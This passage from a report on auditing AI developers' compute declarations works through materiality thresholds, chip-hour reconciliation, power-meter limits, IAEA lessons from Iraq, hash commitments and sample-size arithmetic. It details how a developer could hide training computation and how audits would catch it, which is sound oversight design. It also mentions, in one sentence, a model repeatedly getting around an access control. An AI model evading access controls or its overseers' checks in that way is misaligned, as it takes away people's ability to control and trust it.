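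A 30 percent tolerance on a declared total of 5 × 10^26 is 1.5 × 10^26, enough to train a second model above every current threshold. A developer could record that second model's jobs under the first model's name. The first model's total would be overstated by an amount within the tolerance, and the second model would not appear in the records at all. For a very large developer, an overstatement can therefore be as serious as an understatement. The auditor should apply the 30 percent tolerance only to the declared total of the known model, and use a much smaller limit, based on the thresholds themselves, when looking for undeclared models.

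### Limits for tonnes of carbon dioxide

Emissions auditing is a closer comparison than auditing company accounts, because emissions, like compute, are a physical quantity that companies report to a regulator. In the EU's emissions trading system, independent verifiers check how many tonnes of carbon dioxide each factory, power station or airline has released. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the materiality level at 5 percent of reported emissions for smaller emitters, and at 2 percent for the largest installations and for airlines that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. For a large power station that reports a million tonnes, the materiality level is 20,000 tonnes.

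A percentage suits this system because companies must hand over one emission allowance for every tonne. An undercount of 20,000 tonnes saves the company 20,000 allowances, whether its true total is 1.02 million tonnes or 1.52 million. Under compute rules, by contrast, an additional FLOP has a legal effect only if it takes the model over the threshold.

Under the emissions regulation, a misstatement is material if it exceeds the percentage limit or could affect how the authority treats the report. The verifier may also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances. An audit rule for compute could use nearly the same structure, treating an error as material if it exceeded 30 percent of the declared total or could change which legal duties apply to the model. The second condition would usually determine whether an error is material near a legal threshold, and the first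 would apply far above it.

Later EU rules keep the same structure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) extended the emissions regulation to reports on companies' progress toward climate neutrality and reports on aviation's effects other than carbon dioxide. It sets a single materiality level for each kind of report, and its preamble repeats that errors below that level can be material. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025), which covers emissions from making imported goods such as electricity, sets a 5 percent limit for each type of good. An AI auditor should likewise set materiality for each model, because the thresholds apply to models and not to a company's total compute.

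Emissions verifiers do not count permitted measurement uncertainty as a misstatement, but where the rules set an uncertainty limit, the company must show that it meets the limit, and the verifier checks the supporting information. If data are missing and the company has no approved method for filling the gap, the verifier checks that the company's substitute does not underestimate emissions. The Commission's compute guidelines allow a 30 percent margin but contain no comparable outside check, and the margin depends on the developer's own judgement. An auditor could reasonably accept a margin for compute if the developer provides evidence for its size and makes cautious assumptions where records are missing.

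### Why a percentage fails for incidents

Tonnes and FLOP can be added up, but incidents have no common unit. Suppose a developer's incident register should list 2,000 events but lists only 1,900. The missing 100 could all be minor faults that users barely noticed, or they could include one in which somebody died. The register is 5 percent short in either case, so the percentage doesn't show how serious the omissions are.

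A 5 percent rule also works poorly for a short register. If a developer recorded 12 of 13 incidents, it missed almost 8 percent of them, so the register would fail even if the missing incident was trivial.

An auditor could try to create a common unit by scoring each incident for severity. Suppose a register contains 2,000 minor incidents, each scored 1, and omits one death. If a death scores 1,000, the register is missing a third of the total score. If a death scores 50, the register is missing about 2.4 percent and would pass a 5 percent test. The auditor's conclusion would depend almost entirely on the score for a death, which has no agreed value and which an auditor has no particular authority to choose.

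The scores can't come from the Code of Practice's reporting deadlines either. The deadline is shorter for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure than for a death, presumably because the authorities may need to act sooner, but few people would consider the disruption worse.

An auditor would do better to set materiality by class, as financial auditors do when they use a lower limit for managers' pay. For incidents that the law requires developers to report, the limit should be zero, so that a single omission is material. For less serious events in the developer's own register, the auditor could tolerate some rate of omissions. But a hundred minor events with the same cause may matter more than their individual severity suggests. If a model repeatedly got around the same access control, for instance, a regulator would probably want to know even if no single attempt did harm. The auditor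 should therefore consider both how many events were omitted and what they have in common.

Standards for auditing non-financial reports are moving in a similar direction. The IAASB has approved the withdrawal of ISAE 3410, the international standard for auditing greenhouse gas statements, according to FM magazine's *IAASB withdraws one standard after approval of broader one*. Its replacement, ISSA 5000, covers all kinds of sustainability information. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025) says the new standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. ICAEW's *Exploring the impact of new sustainability assurance standards on engagements* notes that ISAE 3410 will remain in use where national law requires a local version of it.

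The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000* (2025) requires auditors to "determine" materiality for quantitative information but only to "consider" it for qualitative information. For a figure such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, the auditor sets the size of error that would matter. The auditor 
weighs the circumstances when assessing a description, and these include the severity of the impact and possible breaches of the law, according to the consultancy Protiviti's summary, *ISSA 5000*.

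An incident register gives the number of incidents and describes what happened in each. Under the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), misstatements include omitted information and information that is misleading or obscures the facts. By that definition, a register could give the right number of incidents and still be materially wrong, for example if an entry described a serious injury as a "service interruption".

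An auditor examining an AI developer's incident register would probably use ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, and borrow the approach to qualitative information from ISSA 5000. ISSA 5000 itself would not automatically apply unless the developer published the register as part of its sustainability reporting.

A clean random sample can show that omissions are probably rare, but it can't show that there are none. Setting the limit at zero for the most serious incidents therefore creates a difficulty that financial auditors seldom face.

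## Testing whether any computation was left out

No sample from the developer's list of jobs, however large, can include a job that the list omits. In the running example, the auditor has to look outside that list for the 1.4 million chip-hours that would take the model over the EU threshold.

### Records that someone else keeps

Financial auditors use payments made after the year end to look for debts missing from the books. If a company paid $80,000 in January for parts that arrived in December, it owed that money on 31 December, and the accounts should show the debt. Warehouse records of goods received serve the same purpose, since each delivery should lead to a bill. Auditors can also write to regular suppliers, including those the company claims to owe nothing, and ask what it owes them.

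These tests depend on the starting list being independent of anyone trying to hide a debt. A supplier wants to be paid, so it has no reason to omit a delivery, but a warehouse manager who is helping to hide the debt may leave the delivery out of the warehouse records too.

In some businesses the auditor can start from physical capacity. A hotel with 200 rooms has 73,000 room-nights a year, and each is sold, given away or left empty. If a manager leaves a sale out of the books, that room-night has to appear as something else, most likely as an empty room. If the books show 40,000 sales, the auditor can compare the other 33,000 room-nights with the cleaning records.

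### Accounting for every chip-hour

A computing cluster also has a fixed capacity. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the period gives a control total, and all the declared uses must add up to it. For the developer's 20,000 chips over 90 days, the total is 43.2 million chip-hours. The developer must account for each chip-hour as training declared for the model, other declared work or idle time.

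*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a way to check that a country is not secretly running a large training job. The operator of a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors confirm as many of the entries as they can. The operator then has to show that the remaining unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. This is a form of "compute accounting", a term that *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced for estimates of how much computation a cloud customer has used.

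The table shows how such a reconciliation might look for the running example. The 5.62 million chip-hours come from the declaration, and the other rows are invented.

| Use | Chip-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training of this model | 5,620,000 | 13.0% |
| Answering customers' requests | 19,400,000 | 44.9% |
| Training other models | 6,900,000 | 16.0% |
| Experiments and evaluations | 4,200,000 | 9.7% |
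| Idle or under repair | 6,780,000 | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 300,000 | 0.7% |
| **Control total** | **43,200,000** | **100%** |

The auditor had set aside 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP of the tolerable error for jobs missing from the list. At the declared utilisation of 40 percent, the chips could have performed 0.43 × 10^24 FLOP in the unexplained time, which is within that allowance. But a hidden job may have run faster than average. At 60 percent utilisation it could have used 0.64 × 10^24 FLOP, and about twice that in an 8-bit format. The auditor should use the highest plausible rate and ask for a better explanation, even though the developer has accounted for 99.3 percent of its chip time.

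The labels on the other rows matter more than the unexplained remainder, because the idle row alone is almost five times as large as the undercount that matters.

The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the control total. One selected item might be chip 14,302 between 3 and 4 a.m. on day 41, and the developer would have to state what that chip was doing and provide evidence. Hours from an omitted job can still be selected, because the chips it ran on are in the count and its hours must appear under some label. The developer could give those hours a false label, but the auditor has a chance of selecting one of them.

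### Jobs that account for too much time

A developer can report more chip-hours for a real job than the job needed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP because they recalculated intermediate results. An inspector who accepted any such gap without question could miss undeclared work.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out three ways to limit this. One is to give the developer credit only for the time that an efficient operator would have needed:

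chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficient utilisation)

At 40 percent utilisation, the declared run accounts for 5.62 million chip-hours. If the auditor believes a competent developer would have reached 50 percent, the run accounts for only 4.49 million, and the other 1.12 million move to the unexplained row. At 50 percent utilisation, those hours could have produced 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, exactly enough to reach the threshold.

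The auditor could also estimate the operations performed from measurements such as power use, and limit the ratio of that estimate to the number of operations the job required. Finally, the auditor could compare each job's physical pattern, such as its power use over time, with the pattern expected for that kind of work, and count only the hours that match as explained.

All three methods could make an honest developer look suspicious. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A developer may also deliberately sacrifice efficiency when a service has to answer quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that operators achieve in practice and, if necessary, helping the developer to reach it. They consider measurements from outside the chip most suitable where a small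 undeclared share would not be a major concern. In the running example, though, 3.3 percent of the cluster's time is enough to change the developer's legal duties.

Some chips might not need such close attention. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups. Each group could still answer text requests, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code.

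For an agreement that banned large training runs, this might clear the whole customer row of suspicion. It would help less in an audit under the European Commission's rules, which also count generating private synthetic data. Generating such data is the same kind of computation as answering customers, so the auditor would still have to find out where the outputs went.

### Confirming the number of chips

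The reconciliation starts from the developer's statement that it had 20,000 chips. Each chip provides 2,160 chip-hours in 90 days, so 650 undeclared chips could supply the missing 1.4 million. If the stated count is just over 3 percent too low, the developer can account for every hour in the table and still be above the threshold.

Baker and colleagues treat undeclared clusters and undeclared work on known clusters as problems that need separate checks. Someone who wants to hide a violation will choose whichever is less likely to be discovered, so excellent records for known clusters do not make up for a poor search for undeclared ones.

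The closest equivalent of a supplier's statement is a chip seller's sales record. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose tracing a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records to the data centre that should have them. They aim to catch smuggling, but a compute auditor could use the same documents to test completeness by selecting chips from the seller's list and looking for each one in the developer's inventory.

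Document checks have been rated as having low effectiveness on their own. Companies can forge papers or buy through obscure subsidiaries, and many chips pass from server makers to distributors and then to a large network of resellers. Records that US officials already hold show how many chips were shipped over time, not how many are at a site now. If a large developer buys directly from a few sellers, its purchases would probably be easier to trace.

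Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections highly, but these can fail. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. Inspectors should therefore test whether the equipment works. Inspections also cover only the places inspectors visit, so they can reveal extra chips in a declared building but not the existence of an undeclared one.

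Rented chips don't appear in purchase records, so the auditor also needs figures from cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a customer's total use is an upper limit on the size of any single job, even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was running. But a developer can train a model in stages using several providers or accounts, so the auditor would have to find all of them, probably by starting with the developer's payments.

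An ordinary financial audit is unlikely to have done this work already. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, renting 1.4 million chip-hours would cost $2.8 million. If the developer had revenue of $10 billion and its financial auditors set materiality at 1 percent of that, or $100 million, they could miss the entire rental and still be right to approve the accounts.

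A public registry would give the auditor a better starting point than the developer's own list. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners register how many AI chips they have and where, and that inspectors look for a random sample of them. They think this is technically possible within a year, though difficult for the millions of chips already in use, which as far as they know nobody tracks centrally. New chips would be easier, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. A registry that relied only on owners' reports would have the same weakness as the developer's list, so manufacturers should also report their sales to it.

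Both groups of researchers would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A data centre can look like any other industrial building, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Employees may be a more useful source of information. The technical reports for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, according to Baker and colleagues, and many of them might notice a false declaration. It is less clear whether anyone would come forward if the developer involved only a small and loyal group.

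### What a power meter can rule out

A data centre's electricity supplier has its own record of how much power the site used. Every operation takes energy, so that record should put an upper limit on how much computation could have taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight the limit is when the operator is trying to hide computation.

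The researchers assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran. The operator controls everything else. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so the same amount of electricity could have powered very different amounts of computation. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The most computation that could have been hidden is therefore the smaller of what the unexplained energy could power and what the free time could hold. The researchers express this maximum as a share of everything the machine could have computed in the declared number format.

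On Nvidia's A100 chips, declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation, while the cheapest hidden work used about 0.51. The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses apart from its calculations. The result is an upper limit that may not be achievable, and it can exceed 1 because hidden work may run in a faster number format. In experiments with matched energy use, the researchers hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

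The limit falls to 0.34 if the inspector can repeat the declared work on similar hardware and knows the original chip's clock speed. If the hidden work must also resemble one of two realistic language-model workloads, the limit is 0.071, and a narrower range for the background power lowers it to 0.059. But no independent way of reading the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1.

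These measurements come from single chips of one model, using the chip's own energy counter, and Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a limit for a whole facility. In the running example, the developer's cluster could perform 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at peak speed. If the most favourable figure, 0.059, applied to the whole cluster, the developer could hide about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the undercount that matters. The limit would have to be about 0.013 for a meter to rule out an undercount of that size.

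A meter may be better at showing what kind of work took place. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated data-centre power readings to test a method that tracks this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

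The strongest concealment tested hid the training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught 87 percent of runs concealed this way, with about one false alarm per thousand runs. In small-scale tests, an operator using that concealment also needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

The results depend on simulated power readings, and other regular loads can produce a similar rhythm. The developer in the running example openly trains other models, so the method would raise an alarm on any meter that covered that training. It would be more useful in a separate hall that the developer says it uses only to answer customers. Even there, it would not reveal synthetic data generation.

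Power records would probably help most in checking the idle row. In the two studies, an idle A100 used between 63 and 96 watts, and a fully loaded one about 370. If the developer labels a whole hall idle for a week while its electricity use stays near the maximum, the auditor doesn't need a precise model of energy per operation to see that something is wrong.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

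Nuclear inspectors learned from experience that accurate records can be incomplete. Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on whether a country's declaration was correct. It now also asks whether the declaration is complete. Baker and colleagues used this distinction between correctness and completeness as the starting point for their own framework.

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections a few years later. By the 1980s, inspectors were visiting the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year. They counted the reactor fuel there, some of which was highly enriched uranium, and compared it with Iraq's records. As in the chip-hour reconciliation, the opening stock plus deliveries, minus removals, should equal the amount they found. As late as November 1990, the inspectors found no declared material missing.

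Meanwhile, Iraq had thousands of people working on a secret weapons programme. It tried several methods of enriching uranium, mainly one that used large electromagnets, and built undeclared plants for this at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. Iraq also secretly irradiated uranium in a declared reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium.

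The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in the country, but routine inspections were limited to agreed points at declared sites. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information of its own about where to look.

After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 gave inspectors access to any site in Iraq. Iraq still denied having an enrichment programme. Foreign intelligence helped the inspectors follow equipment that Iraq was moving around. In June they photographed a convoy carrying the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July, and in September the inspectors found documents about the design of a nuclear weapon.

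North Korea soon added to the pressure for reform. In 1992 the IAEA's laboratory results suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and in 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspect sites.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. In addition to its nuclear material, a country that adopts it has to report on activities such as mining uranium, doing related research, making parts for enrichment equipment, and exporting specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

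The protocol is voluntary, although more than 140 countries have brought it into force. Without it, the IAEA will normally conclude only that a country's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to all of the country's nuclear material only if the protocol is in force and a broader evaluation has found no sign of undeclared activities.

An auditor of AI compute should follow the same practice. The inspectors checked Iraq's declared fuel properly, but a larger sample of that fuel would have revealed nothing about Tarmiya. Likewise, unless an independent party has confirmed the number of chips, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the chips the developer declared. The IAEA's dependence on outside information is also relevant to AI audits. According to Baker and colleagues, the agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than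 through its own work.

Unlike uranium enrichment, which leaves particles that inspectors may find years later, a finished computation leaves no comparable trace on the chip. If nobody recorded the power use or kept the logs at the time, the auditor can't obtain them later.

Undeclared work on declared equipment is also a bigger problem for compute than for nuclear fuel. If Iraq had removed fuel from the declared stock, inspectors could have noticed it was missing at their next visit. A chip is still in its rack after an undeclared job, and the developer can describe the hours it used as serving customers or idle time. A company that already owns a large cluster would probably find it easier to hide work this way than to build a secret cluster.

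A national regulator can have powers that the IAEA lacked in Iraq. Courts can force a developer to hand over records, and the regulator can separately question the companies that sold the developer chips, computing time and electricity. These powers are weaker when the chips are in another country or when the developer's own government wants to hide them. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers. To have powers closer to those the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA, it would also need regular reports from chip sellers and cloud providers, and the right to inspect data centres at short notice.

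## Drawing a sample of fixed size

The developer in the running example attributes 37.6 million chip-hours to customers, other projects or idle time. If slightly more than 1.4 million of them went into the model, the model is above the EU threshold. To be certain that this had not happened, an auditor would have to examine about 36.2 million hours, leaving fewer than 1.4 million unchecked. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about financial records, and adds that an auditor who accepts a small chance of error can stop much earlier. With a risk limit of 5 percent, 79 randomly chosen hours are enough, provided the developer has labelled all 79 correctly.

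### Freezing the records before the draw

A random sample is useful only if the developer can't adjust its records to suit it. The developer should therefore lock its records before anyone knows which hours the auditor will examine.

The developer first freezes a list with one row for each chip-hour, giving the chip, the hour and a label such as "answering customers" or "idle". It then commits to the list by giving the auditor the list's hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash, and with a good hash function it is impractical to find another file with the same hash. The auditor can therefore tell later whether the developer has altered the list, without having seen it in advance.

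The commitment should also cover the logs behind each label. Otherwise the developer could wait for the draw and then forge evidence for the 79 selected hours, which is much easier than forging it for millions. If the developer hashes each hour's logs separately, it can reveal the logs for the selected hours and keep the rest confidential. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all 43.2 million hours take up about 1.4 gigabytes. The log of an idle hour may be so predictable that an outsider could guess its contents and confirm the guess by hashing it. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing.

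Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes the same order of work for a treaty between rival states. Devices on a data centre's network cables hash the traffic as it passes and send the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the operator fails the challenge.

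In that design, the operator commits to its records almost as soon as the work takes place. A developer that commits only at the end of a 90-day period has up to 90 days to invent a consistent story. An auditor could ask for a new hash every day, so that a dishonest developer would have to choose its false labels before it knew how much computation the model would need. Even then, a hash proves only that a record has not changed since it was hashed, so it would not expose a label that was false from the start.

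After the commitment, the auditor needs a seed, a number from which a computer generates the list of rows to examine. The same seed always produces the same list, so anyone can check the draw by repeating it. Neither side should be able to choose or predict the seed. If the developer had hidden just enough computation to reach the threshold, about one seed in 20 would still produce a clean sample of 79 hours, and someone who could try seeds in private would soon find one. A simple solution is to roll a ten-sided die 20 times in front of both parties. They should agree beforehand on the software and the order of the rows, because changing either would change the selection.

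### The factor of 3

Attribute sampling treats each item as either right or wrong and leads to a conclusion about the share that are wrong. If that share is p, one random draw misses the wrong items with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this probability to be no higher than the risk limit. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

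n = ln(risk limit) / ln(1 − p)

and the auditor rounds the result up. GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, has a table of sample sizes in its *Financial Audit Manual*. For 90 percent confidence that no more than 5 percent of items are wrong, the table gives 45 items with no errors. The formula gives ln(0.10) / ln(0.95), or 44.9.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so for a 5 percent risk limit the formula becomes

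n ≈ 3 / p

This is the factor of 3 in auditors' tables for 95 percent confidence. The factor is 2.3 for 90 percent confidence and 4.6 for 99 percent. At 95 percent confidence, it rises to 4.75 if the sample contains one error and 6.30 if it contains two.

An auditor who expects a few errors can allow for them by drawing a larger sample from the start. In GAO's table, a sample of 45 items allows no errors, 78 allows one, and 105 allows two. GAO advises against enlarging a sample after a disappointing result unless the auditor had planned for this. Each additional attempt would give bad records another chance to pass.

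Discovery sampling is attribute sampling in which the auditor plans to find no errors. It suits a search for deliberate concealment, because one false record is reason enough to investigate further. It needs few items because it tests only whether the hidden share is below a chosen limit. After 79 clean draws, the auditor can conclude that the hidden share is probably below 3.7 percent, but can't tell whether it is zero or 3 percent. Shekhar and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true one. An auditor using that formula would need about 1,350 draws to estimate the hidden share to within 3.7 percentage points, whatever its size.

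### Sampling by value

Monetary-unit sampling applies similar arithmetic to dollars. Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $3 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $90,000, or 3 percent. Dividing 3 by 0.03 gives 100 draws, one for every $30,000. The auditor picks a random dollar within the first $30,000 and every 30,000th dollar after it, then selects the invoices that contain those dollars. An invoice for $15,000 has a 50 percent chance of selection, and the auditor is certain to select any invoice of $30,000 or more.

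Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts at six large audit firms and found that this method was the dominant statistical method for testing amounts. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out ready-made sampling plans for audits of EU spending programmes. Its two statistical methods are this one and simple random sampling, in which every item has the same chance of selection.

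If a selected invoice is only partly wrong, the auditor still needs an upper limit for the error in the whole account. A common choice is the Stringer bound, one of the standard methods listed in *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007). At 95 percent confidence it is

upper limit = interval × (3.00 + 1.75 t₁ + 1.55 t₂ + …)

Here t₁ is the largest error as a share of the recorded amount, t₂ is the next largest, and so on. The numbers 1.75 and 1.55 are the steps between the factors 3.00, 4.75 and 6.30. Suppose the auditor finds one error, an invoice recorded at $20,000 that should have been $10,000. The upper limit is $30,000 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.5), or $116,250. That exceeds the tolerable $90,000, although the best estimate of the total error is only $15,000. The bound tends to be cautious, so it sometimes leads auditors to reject sound accounts.

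### Why understated jobs escape

Monetary-unit sampling suits overstatement because the larger an item's recorded amount, the more likely it is to be selected. With an interval of $30,000, an auditor is certain to select a $5,000 sale that the company recorded as $50,000. A $50,000 debt would also be certain to be selected if the company recorded it correctly, but recording it as $5,000 reduces the chance to one in six, and recording it as zero reduces the chance to zero.

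The same thing would happen if the auditor sampled a developer's job records in proportion to their declared FLOP. The declared total is 8.0 × 10^24 and the material undercount is 2.0 × 10^24. Dividing that undercount by 3 gives a sampling interval of about 0.67 × 10^24 and a sample of 12. Suppose the developer recorded a job that took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP as 0.1 × 10^24, an error large enough on its own to take the model over the threshold. An accurate record of the job would have been certain to enter the sample, but the false one has only a 15 percent chance. The auditor therefore has an 85 percent risk of missing this material error, rather than the intended 5 percent.

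The Stringer bound fails here too, because it assumes that no error is larger than the recorded amount. Shekhar and colleagues make the same assumption, explaining that a company can lose at most the full value of a recorded sale. The error in the false job record is 21 times the recorded amount, and nothing in the record limits how large it could have been.

Giving every job the same chance of selection would not help much. If one of the developer's 1,000 job records were false, a sample of 50 would include it only 5 percent of the time.

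### Sampling chip-hours

An auditor can avoid this problem by sampling chip-hours from the control total and checking the other rows for hours that belong to the model, since an understatement in one row is an overstatement in another. Financial auditors do something similar, which GAO calls directional testing. Every error in double-entry bookkeeping affects at least two accounts, so they may check assets only for items that don't exist and debts only for items that are missing, and rely on the links between accounts to reveal the opposite errors.

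Every chip-hour has the same chance of selection, and its label is either right or wrong. A job that ran for 1.4 million chip-hours fills 1.4 million rows of the list, regardless of the FLOP figure the developer reports. The more chip time the developer hides, the more likely the auditor is to find some of it.

To hide 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, the developer needs 1,404,000 of the 37.58 million remaining hours, so p is 3.74 percent. The formula gives

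n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0374) = 78.7

so the auditor needs 79 draws. If the developer had hidden exactly that much, all 79 would miss it with a probability of 4.9 percent.

A hidden job that ran faster would need fewer hours and would be harder to find. At the chips' peak speed, it would need 562,000 hours, or 1.5 percent of the remaining hours, and the auditor would need 199 draws. Real training jobs don't reach peak speed, but a hidden job using 8-bit calculations, which run about twice as fast, would need about the same number of hours at half its own peak. 199 draws is the safer choice unless the auditor can rule out such a job.

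| Declared (10^24 FLOP) | Hours to hide at 40% utilisation | Share of remaining hours | Draws at 40% utilisation | Draws at full peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 1,404,000 | 3.7% | 79 | 199 |
| 9.0 | 702,000 | 1.9% | 156 | 392 |
| 9.9 | 70,000 | 0.19% | about 1,545 | about 3,865 |

All of these figures hold at 95 percent confidence, provided that the auditor recognises every false label in the sample, the chip count is right, and the chips ran no faster than the developer says during the hours declared for the model. The auditor has to test the last two conditions separately.

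The developer could not explain 300,000 hours in the earlier reconciliation. If the auditor left them in the list, a sample of 79 would have a 47 percent chance of including at least one, which the auditor would have to treat as an error. It makes more sense to remove these hours and assume that they all went into the model. At 40 percent utilisation, they account for 0.43 × 10^24 FLOP. The sample then has to rule out another 1.57 × 10^24 FLOP in the other 37.3 million hours, which takes 100 draws.

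If one label is false, the auditor can't accept the declaration, but the error doesn't prove that the model is above the threshold. Each of the 79 selected hours represents about 476,000 others, or 0.68 × 10^24 FLOP, so one false label raises the best estimate of the model's total to 8.7 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence rises to 11.1 × 10^24, which is above it. To be able to accept the declaration after one false label, the auditor would have to draw 126 hours from the start.

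Cluster size affects the required sample size more than financial auditors would expect. The PCAOB's rule that sample size barely depends on population size holds when the tolerable error is a fixed share of the population. That is often true in company audits because materiality usually grows with the company, but a compute threshold does not grow with the cluster. If the developer had 200,000 chips instead of 20,000, the same 1.4 million hidden hours would be 0.33 percent of the remaining hours, and the auditor would need 909 draws instead of 79.

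GAO allows auditors to treat several locations as one population if their controls belong to one overall system. Otherwise, they sample and evaluate each location separately. For a compute threshold, the auditor should combine the hours from all of a developer's data centres into one list. If each site were evaluated separately, a developer could hide 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at each of two sites, and both would be within a limit of 2.0 × 10^24 although the model was well above the threshold.

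### Sample sizes at audit firms

A sample of 79 would not look unusual to a financial auditor. For its *Thematic Review* (2023), the FRC, the UK regulator, entered the same invented case into the sample-size calculators of seven firms. The case had a population of £31.5 million, about 26 times the performance materiality of £1.2 million. This is close to the ratio in the running example, where the remaining hours are about 27 times the number that matters. The risk in the FRC's case was high, and there was no evidence from other tests. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items.

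Samples are often smaller in practice. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, most samples for testing amounts had between 10 and 100 items. For tests of controls, the firms' usual settings led to samples of 22 to 59. Much of the variation comes from how far auditors rely on other evidence. When testing amounts, the firms used confidence levels from 30 to about 95 percent, with the lowest for low-risk accounts where other checks had worked well. At 30 percent confidence, an auditor in the running example would examine 10 chip-hours.

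That would be hard to justify for an AI developer, whose controls lack a long record of outside testing. The FRC found that even in ordinary audits, several teams had overestimated the strength of their other evidence and selected too few items. Some teams had also entered "random" in the calculator but picked items haphazardly, meaning without a structured method. Five of the six firms in the earlier survey allowed this. Haphazard selection may do little harm when errors are honest mistakes, but a developer with something to hide could learn which records auditors tend to pick.

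Fixed limits on sample size would also be risky. The European Commission requires at least 30 items in a statistical sample of EU spending, but lets auditors stop at 50 for many programmes whose management systems have good ratings. With 50 draws, a developer that had hidden just enough computation to reach the threshold would have a 15 percent chance of escaping detection. A clean sample of that size could rule out only hidden computation above about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1.5 times the undercount that matters.

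### Jobs that run in blocks

Training jobs run on thousands of chips for days at a time, so any false labels are likely to be next to each other in the list. This does not affect a simple random sample. If 3.7 percent of the rows have false labels, each draw has a 3.7 percent chance of selecting one, whether they are scattered or all in one block.

The PCAOB also accepts systematic sampling, in which the auditor chooses a random starting point and then takes, for example, every hundredth item. This is less safe for computing records because they have regular patterns. Suppose the list covers all 43.2 million chip-hours in order of time, with 20,000 rows for each hour, one per chip. An auditor who took every 480,000th row would get 90 draws, all for the same chip at the same time of day. The sample would miss any hidden job that ran only on other chips.

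Auditors may also want to draw whole days or racks, because logs stored together are easier to retrieve. But hours from the same day or rack are not independent evidence. Suppose a hidden run took over the entire cluster for three of the 90 days, using 1.44 million chip-hours. If the auditor draws ten days at random and checks eight chip-hours from each, the sample has 80 items but a 70 percent chance of missing the run. Checking every chip-hour on those ten days would not improve the odds. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the three days, the auditor would have to draw 57 of the 90.

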